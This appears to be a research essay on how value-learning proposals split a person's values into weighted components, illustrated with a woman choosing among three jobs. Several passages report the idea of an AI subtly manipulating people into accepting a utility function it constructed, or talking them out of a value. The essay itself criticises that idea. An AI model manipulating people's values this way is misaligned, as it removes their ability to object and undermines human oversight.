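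A harder problem for value learning is how to measure the distances between components. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave that to the user, and two obvious measures give different answers for Mara. If distance depends on how the components rank her current offers, her children and her parents may count as one value today and as two next month, when she has different offers. If it depends on the meaning of the words, the assistant has to decide how much closer "children" is to "parents" than "income" is to "craft". The assistant also has to choose the radius. With a distance of 1 between the two parts, doubling the radius would lower family time's total weight from 43% to 38%.

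Similarity can also be a bad reason to reduce a component's weight. Mara may care about her children and, separately, about her parents, even if the same jobs are good for both. If she would give up $10,000 a year for an evening a week with either, an evening a week with each could well be worth $20,000 to her. The assistant should then leave both components at full weight. Sharing weight between similar components makes sense when the assistant has no exchange rates and would otherwise weight every item on its list equally. Even then, it has to group or compare the components somehow, as Stuart Armstrong's proposal does with a clustering step.

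### Splits that preserve the result

If the assistant already has a weight for family time, it can split family time without changing the result. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove this for a rule called logarithmic pooling. They treat an agent, such as a language model, as a combination of subagents. Each subagent i is a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. The combined distribution is

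P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × ... × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

where the weights β add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted sum, with log Pᵢ as the utility function of subagent i. Dividing by Z subtracts the same amount from the utility of every outcome. Unlike rescaling to a common range, it doesn't stretch or shrink the gaps between options.

Suppose family time gives jobs A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, income gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and craft gives them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. If each component has a weight of a third, the pool gives each job a probability of a third. If we duplicate family time and weight all four components equally, the probabilities become 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26. If the two copies instead split the original weight, with a sixth each, each job's probability is a third again.

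The parts don't have to be identical. Suppose "children" favours the jobs in the ratio 12 : 3 : 1 and "parents" in the ratio 3 : 3 : 1. Multiplying these term by term gives 36 : 9 : 1, and taking square roots gives 6 : 3 : 1, the original ratio for family time. So the two parts, with a weight of one sixth each, can replace family time without changing the pool. Lee and colleagues prove that this always works if the parts' weights add up to the original weight and the parts, pooled in those proportions, reproduce the original component.

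These conditions take the original component and its weight as given, so they can't show that the original division was right. Other results in the paper show that the pool tells us little about its components. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a pool of two or more different components, whatever their number and for almost any choice of weights, because we can choose all but one of the components freely and then solve for the last. We can even fix some components in advance and add at least two more that bring the pool back to the required distribution. For example, we could attribute to Mara a strong dislike of her own craft, as long as we also gave her other components that cancelled it out.

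A split that leaves the pool unchanged can still affect whether the components benefit from pooling. Lee and colleagues say that a component benefits if its expected utility, measured by log Pᵢ, is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. They prove that a component can benefit while one of its parts loses. Family time as a whole might gain from the compromise with income and craft, while time with Mara's parents does worse. They also show that the parts can't all gain if each is only a slight variation on the whole. An assistant that accepted a compromise only when every component benefited could therefore accept one when "family" is a single component, but reject the same one when "family" is split into "children" and "parents".

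## How value-learning proposals divide a person's values

An assistant can split family time without changing the result only if it already treats family time as a component and knows its weight. Value-learning proposals therefore need a way to identify components and their weights. Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda, one of the most detailed plans for doing this, describes how to turn a person's many small preferences into a single utility function.

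### Collecting partial preferences

Armstrong helped to prove that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's preferences, so in the agenda he looks for them in people's mental models. He defines a partial preference as a comparison a person makes in their mental model between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Its weight is how strongly the person feels it. Armstrong calls this definition a normative assumption, because researchers choose to count these comparisons as preferences and no fact about the brain requires this.

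At any moment, Mara has only a few such comparisons in mind. To find the rest, the assistant would ask "one-step hypotheticals", which are questions about imagined situations that need little explanation. Longer questions could give her preferences she didn't have before. If a question sets off a long chain of reasoning, her answer combines several partial preferences, and the assistant has to tell such answers from simple ones. When it asks whether job A would be better for her family, Mara might picture one evening at home, or weigh her children, her parents and how tired she would be. The assistant therefore starts dividing her values as soon as it interprets her answers.

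Some concepts also stop making sense in unfamiliar situations. Armstrong's example is a preference for "natural" products, which people associate with health, tradition and low pollution. If "natural" no longer makes sense, the learner can replace that preference with three, one for each association. Someone then has to decide whether the three share the original weight.

### Building the utility function

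The agenda combines the partial preferences in five steps:

1. Group similar partial preferences together.
2. Extend each group into a full preference, which ranks every possible world by that group's criterion. A fear of being mugged, for instance, might become a dislike of pain, violence and theft in general.
3. Normalise the full preferences, so that they are on a common scale.
4. Multiply each one by its weight and add them up.
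5. Raise or lower the weights to fit the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous.

The grouping step is the most obvious place where someone chooses a division. Armstrong contrasts it with the method of a man who used a spreadsheet to find a partner, listing his subgoals first and then ranking the candidates on each. In the agenda, a clustering algorithm, which sorts similar items into groups, would instead find the subgoals from the comparisons. But the algorithm needs a measure of similarity, and usually a setting that affects how many groups it finds. One setting might separate Mara's children from her parents, and another might put income and craft together.

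Armstrong suggests that meta-preferences could guide the grouping. If Mara wants to be a better daughter, she already has some idea of what that involves, and the assistant could use that idea to form a separate group of values. This gives her a say in the division, but only where she has such a meta-preference.

Armstrong's agenda makes one division in advance, between world preferences and identity preferences. Wanting some human to understand black holes is a world preference, whereas wanting to understand them yourself is an identity preference. The agenda separates the two even for people who don't distinguish them much, because identity preferences seem more fragile to Armstrong, who worries that humanity could disappear even while an AI satisfied humanity's preferences. Armstrong wants the process to learn as many distinctions as possible from the person, so the agenda doesn't build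 in a division between selfish and altruistic preferences, or between moral and non-moral ones.

The two kinds might also need different aggregation rules. Armstrong thinks the person's own exchange rates should ultimately decide, but suggests that a learner could combine identity preferences using something close to a minimum, so that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Mara's three jobs tie when the assistant adds up their Borda points. Suppose the assistant instead treats family time and craft as identity preferences, about being a present mother and a skilled worker, and counts only the lower of the two scores. A gets 1 point, and B and C get none. Adding income brings the totals to 1, 2 and 1, so B wins. The assistant would pick the job that is worst for Mara's craft because it has replaced two identity scores with one while still counting income in full.

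The meta-preferences in the last step can be just as decisive. If Mara's shame about her craft lowers the craft's weight even slightly, the three-way tie becomes a win for B. Armstrong wants to filter out preferences that rest on false beliefs, so the agenda would discount her shame if it came from, for example, a mistaken belief that proud people treat others badly. It would still count shame that didn't depend on any factual belief.

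### A toy model with weights

Armstrong tried out parts of the agenda in a series of short posts. In *Toy model piece 2*, preferences with a wider spread of scores affect a normalised sum more. Armstrong accepts this because the widely spread preference in the example rules out only one possible world.

*Toy model piece #5* describes a more serious problem with adding normalised preferences. Suppose someone makes five comparisons between jobs P, Q, R, S and T, each with a weight of 1. They prefer P to Q, Q to R, P to R, Q to S, and Q to T. The simple method gives half a point to the better job in each comparison, takes half a point from the worse one, and adds up the results:

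| Method | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding normalised preferences | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Minimising energy, with Q set to 0 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 | −1 | −1 |

The simple method ranks P and Q equally, although the person prefers P in the only direct comparison between them. Q does well because the person happened to compare it with more jobs that are worse. One more such comparison would put Q ahead.

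Armstrong's alternative treats each comparison as a target for the gap between two utilities. If someone prefers one job to another with weight w, the gap should be w. The targets often conflict, so the learner chooses the utilities that minimise a quantity that Armstrong calls energy:

energy = sum over all comparisons of w × (w − [U(better) − U(worse)])²

In the example, the gap between P and R is 1 by direct comparison and 2 when the two comparisons through Q are added. The method gives a gap of 1.33.

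The weight appears twice in this formula because it sets both the size of the target gap and the importance of reaching it. Armstrong argues that the two usually go together in people: someone who barely prefers one option to another also won't mind much if the final ranking reverses them. But a preference's influence then depends on the square of its weight, which makes the result sensitive to splitting. When all the comparisons are between jobs A and B, the formula gives:

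U(A) − U(B) = (squared weights favouring A − squared weights favouring B) / total weight

Suppose family time favours A with a weight of 1.2, and income favours B with a weight of 1:

| How the assistant treats family time | Calculation | U(A) − U(B) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One preference with a weight of 1.2 | (1.44 − 1) / 2.2 | 0.20 | A |
| Two preferences with a weight of 0.6 each | (0.36 + 0.36 − 1) / 2.2 | −0.13 | B |

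This split would change nothing in an ordinary weighted sum. It would also not affect the energy method if every target gap were 1 and the weights only set the importance of each comparison. But a mild preference on its own would then create as large a gap as a strong one.

The method needs another assumption when no chain of comparisons connects two groups of options. Armstrong gives every such group the same average utility. When a reader asked why, Armstrong replied that no information distinguished the groups. Suppose Mara has compared A only with B, and a job in Paris only with one in Rome. She prefers A to B and Paris to Rome, so with weights of 1, A and Paris both get 0.5. If she also ranks Paris above a terrible job in Oslo, Paris rises to 0.67 and ranks above A, although she has never compared the two.

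### Do these choices matter?

Armstrong acknowledges that a designer could carry out the process in many ways, but hopes the differences won't matter much because each version should avoid disasters. That hope is plausible for outcomes that nearly all of a person's preferences reject. For example, Armstrong imagines an AI that ends all meaningful human contact because contact can be painful. Most people strongly prefer to avoid total loneliness, so almost any way of grouping their preferences would rule this out. Similarly, no sensible division of Mara's values would lead the assistant to accept a job with dull work, low pay and no days off.

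The choice between A, B and C is different because the jobs are nearly tied, so the grouping, the treatment of identity and the weights can each change the winner. The protection against disasters can also depend on the division. Under the energy formula, one prohibition with a weight of 3 beats an opposing preference with a weight of 2, since their squares are 9 and 4. If the learner splits the prohibition into nine narrower ones with a weight of a third each, their squares add up to 1, and the opposing preference wins. The formula allows this, though it is an extreme case because a real person would probably feel strongly about each narrow prohibition.

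### Is there anything to discover?

Charlie Steiner, who also works on value learning, objected to the idea that the utility function is somewhere inside the person. He argues that a person is a collection of atoms and has preferences only under a description that leaves out most of the physical detail. On this view, the preferences belong to the AI's model of the person. Once a designer has chosen the model and the learning procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. Steiner thinks the AI should aim to model people as they want to be modelled.

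Armstrong largely agreed, and gave this as a reason to describe the AI as constructing the utility function rather than learning it. According to some moral theories, there is a single correct function to discover, but Armstrong thinks none of them provides an effective way to find it.

Steiner has suggested that a good AI might use around 10,000 partial models of a person, most of them overlapping, whereas people who talk about subagents usually imagine a couple of dozen distinct ones. If so, Mara's values don't have a definite number of components. Giving each model equal weight would make little sense, because the number of models that include family time would depend on how the AI happened to build them.

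Some divisions are still better than others. Mara can reject a description of herself that she finds absurd or insulting, and her objections are especially important if there is nothing else to check the result against. Armstrong expects people to resist when an AI tells them what they really prefer, and suggests that if we were confident the constructed function was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. Such manipulation would remove one of the few ways to find out that the AI had divided someone's values badly.

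### Which part of the person to align with

In 2018 Jan Kulveit approached the problem from a model of the mind in which many subsystems pursue their own aims and a person's decisions result from their interactions. An AI that wanted to serve such a person could aim for at least four different things:

| Target | What Mara's assistant would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The result of her own weighing, without asking | Accept the job it expects her to approve of | A capable assistant could manipulate her into approving |
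| The result of her own weighing, after asking | Ask her and follow the answer | The questions can change the answer |
| The whole system, including how she weighs things | Model how her considerations interact | Giving the model more time to think may strengthen some parts more than others |
| An indirect target, such as "what she wants it to do" | Work out for itself what that means | There may be several stable answers |

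Kulveit compares learning what a person wants to learning what a corporation wants. We could watch what the corporation does, ask through an official channel, or study the people who work there, and each method might give a different answer.

The choice of questions matters because different questions draw on different parts of a person's values. Suppose the assistant asks Mara one question before accepting a job for her. If it asks where she wants to be at dinner time, she thinks of her children and picks A. If it asks how she will pay for a new roof, she picks B. If it asks which job she would be proud to describe to an old classmate, she picks C. Each answer is sincere, and all three questions are short, so Armstrong's limit on long hypotheticals wouldn't stop her choice from changing with the question. Flanigan and Si's method of asking people for their priorities has a similar weakness,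 though asking about many cases should reduce it.

The assistant could ask Mara how to combine her considerations, but Kulveit expects the same difficulty there. Depending on the questions, the same person might come to want an AI to follow either their explicit reasoning or feelings they can't put into words. Either answer could then remain stable, because the person's meta-preferences would support it. Armstrong responded that the process should preserve all of a person's meta-preferences to some degree, but someone still has to choose that degree.

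Asking people about their values also reaches mainly the conscious part of the mind, which spends much of its time explaining their behaviour to others. Kulveit suspects that values learned from this part would mostly reflect social norms. Mara's stated priorities could then be a poor guide to her values if, for example, she names family first because people expect a mother to.

### Predicting the whole verdict

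Perhaps the assistant could avoid components and learn to predict which job Mara would choose. Steiner's *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) gives a reason to consider this. Image recognition researchers spent years designing features by hand, but much larger models with far more computing power and almost no hand-designed features later did better. Steiner sees Armstrong's agenda as another list of hand-designed parts. A large model might learn how Mara combines her considerations without anyone naming, grouping or normalising them.

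But Steiner doesn't think prediction alone is enough. Judging a model only by how well it predicts behaviour favours describing people in more physical detail than they use themselves. Today, the goal of being "healthy" and a list of the states of someone's organs may lead to the same treatments. If machines could replace the organs, a person who wanted to be healthy might accept them, while an AI that had learned the list would refuse.

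A commenter replied that people manage to learn the values of foreigners whose brains represent the world differently, and that any very capable AI will need to generalise well anyway. The AI could look for cases where reasonable interpretations of someone's values disagree and ask about those, which would work for many ordinary decisions. Steiner answered that generalising can mean predicting familiar kinds of verdict, predicting verdicts in new situations, or finding better answers than people would give, and that progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others. An AI that copied people perfectly would also copy the foolish answers they sometimes give about distant situations to protect their self-image.

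A predictor still faces part of the problem of division. Mara's verdict depends on when someone asks her and what she is thinking about, so the designer has to choose which verdict to predict. If the training data mix several kinds of occasion, the model combines them in proportions that nobody chose, as Siththaranjan and colleagues found with hidden context. There is some evidence that components help when data are scarce, since Decomposed Reward Models predicted preferences from a few examples better than a single score did. For Mara's three offers, what she would decide after a week of careful thought seems a sensible target, but the assistant would rarely have examples of such decisions to learn from.

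### Training one model on opposing preferences

Some recent work keeps opposing preferences available in a single model. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* uses four pairs: taking or avoiding risks, competing or collaborating, immediate or delayed rewards, and intuitive or analytical decisions. In its method, paired fine-tuning, the model sees the same scenario with an answer for each side of a pair, and training reduces its errors on both together. The researchers used 1,000 training examples, and then tested whether the model could pick the option that fitted whichever preference the prompt specified. The table shows average accuracy on the paper's own dataset of dilemmas:

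| Model | No extra training | Best method using one side | Best other method using both sides | Paired fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.9% | 63.4% | 79.8% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0% | 67.5% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.9% | 84.4% | 87.0% | 88.9% |

Training on only one side can badly reduce accuracy on the other. After ordinary fine-tuning on one side, the smallest model had an accuracy of 85% on that side and 35% on the opposite one. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from including both sides rather than from the details of the new method. On a second dataset, ordinary fine-tuning on both sides matched the paper's highest accuracy, 96.67%.

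The results show that one model can express opposing preferences on request, so a designer needn't merge them just to fit them into one system. But the researchers chose the four pairs in advance, and the test specified which preference to follow. A similar model could give Mara a good argument for job A based on family and another for job B based on income, without being able to determine which job she should take. The method can also infer a preference from three past choices, but this wouldn't settle which preference to follow if those choices conflicted.

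### Two values, or one value that depends on context?

A person can make opposite choices while acting on a single value. Suppose Mara phones her parents on weekdays and visits them on Sundays because she wants to stay close to them. A value learner might mistakenly infer separate values for phoning and visiting. Her conflict over jobs A and B is different, because family time still favours A and income still favours B when she knows everything relevant about both. A reasonable test is to specify the context and ask her again. If the disagreement disappears, one conditional preference can explain it, but if it remains, she may have two values in conflict.

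Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, tested how AI models respond when a user's stored memories disagree. Their benchmark, TANGLE, has 541 cases about 40 fictional people. Each case contains 8 to 11 main memories, six others on related topics, and a request that leaves out the information needed to resolve the disagreement. The cases are of three types, which have different implications for dividing someone's values:

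| Type of disagreement | Cases | Example | Implication | Average score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on context | 193 | The best way to contact someone varies with the work they are doing | One conditional preference | 14.8–15.0 |
| Behaviour keeps changing | 121 | Someone repeatedly adopts and abandons a sleep schedule | Could be two values, or one that is hard to act on | 10.1–10.8 |
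| Sources contradict each other | 227 | A written insurance policy conflicts with a verbal exception | A dispute about facts, not values | 11.6–11.9 |

The ranges give the average scores from two AI judges, which rated five models on whether they noticed the disagreement, explained it, expressed suitable confidence, asked useful questions and stayed faithful to the memories. Every model scored lowest on asking useful questions. In cases where behaviour kept changing, the models described the history accurately, scoring about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness to the memories, but seldom asked what would explain it, scoring about 0.7 for their questions.

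Simple rules do badly because they discard context. When Yang and colleagues applied a majority vote to the context-dependent cases, 28% of the votes were tied. A clear majority can also mislead. If Mara phones her parents five days a week and visits them on Sundays, a vote among her memories favours phoning them, even on a Sunday.

An assistant may also lose the context before it starts to reason. Yang and colleagues tested four systems that extract memories from long conversations. The best preserved the full disagreement in 91.7% of cases, and the worst in 46.2%. If a system records the phone calls and the visits but not the days, Mara's conditional preference looks like a conflict. If it records only the calls, it loses half of the preference.

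The benchmark doesn't test whether models can distinguish a conditional preference from a real conflict of values, because its context-dependent cases always have a context that would resolve them. The distinction can also be hard to draw, since any conflict can be described as a conditional preference if the context is detailed enough. Mara might favour income whenever she has just looked at her bank balance, and family time whenever she has just put her children to bed. We could call this one preference that depends on what she did last. But she probably wouldn't agree that income should matter more because she had checked her balance, whereas she might well agree that living near her parents should matter more if they became ill. If she endorses the condition, that is therefore better evidence of a single conditional value than the pattern of her choices alone.

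### Preferences in layers

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals that serve as means to something else, identity, and abstract values. In their example, someone pursues income to support their family, but the longer hours undermine that commitment. They suggest the person may need to revise the income goal so that it supports the family again.

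If Mara wants income only for her family's sake, counting income and family time as separate components counts some of the same concern twice. The assistant could include the money's benefits under family time instead of counting income separately. If this doesn't change her family-time ranking, the Borda count gives A three points, C two and B one, so A wins. If she also wants money for herself, the assistant should keep that desire as a separate component.

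Kanwal and Tran also propose a limit on how much conflict between layers an AI may cause over time. One of their suggested measures, for cases where only rankings are reliable, is based on the number of pairs of options that two layers rank in opposite orders. This measure depends on the division too. Suppose the assistant applies it to Mara's components and averages over every pair of them:

| Division | Average number of job pairs in opposite orders, out of 3 |
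|---|---|
| Children, parents, income, craft | 1.67 |
| Family time, income, craft | 2 |
| Family time, career (ranked C, B, A) | 3 |

Here the jobs rank A, B, C under both "children" and "parents". Mara's situation is the same in every row, but with a limit of 2.5, the assistant would find too much conflict only in the last row.

An AI could also reduce the conflict by persuading Mara to stop caring about her craft. Kanwal and Tran recognise the risk of manipulation and propose other limits, including a requirement that the person endorse the outcome in retrospect. But they would judge endorsement by the person's preferences at the end, which the AI may have helped to shape. Mara might therefore approve of having been talked out of caring about her craft.
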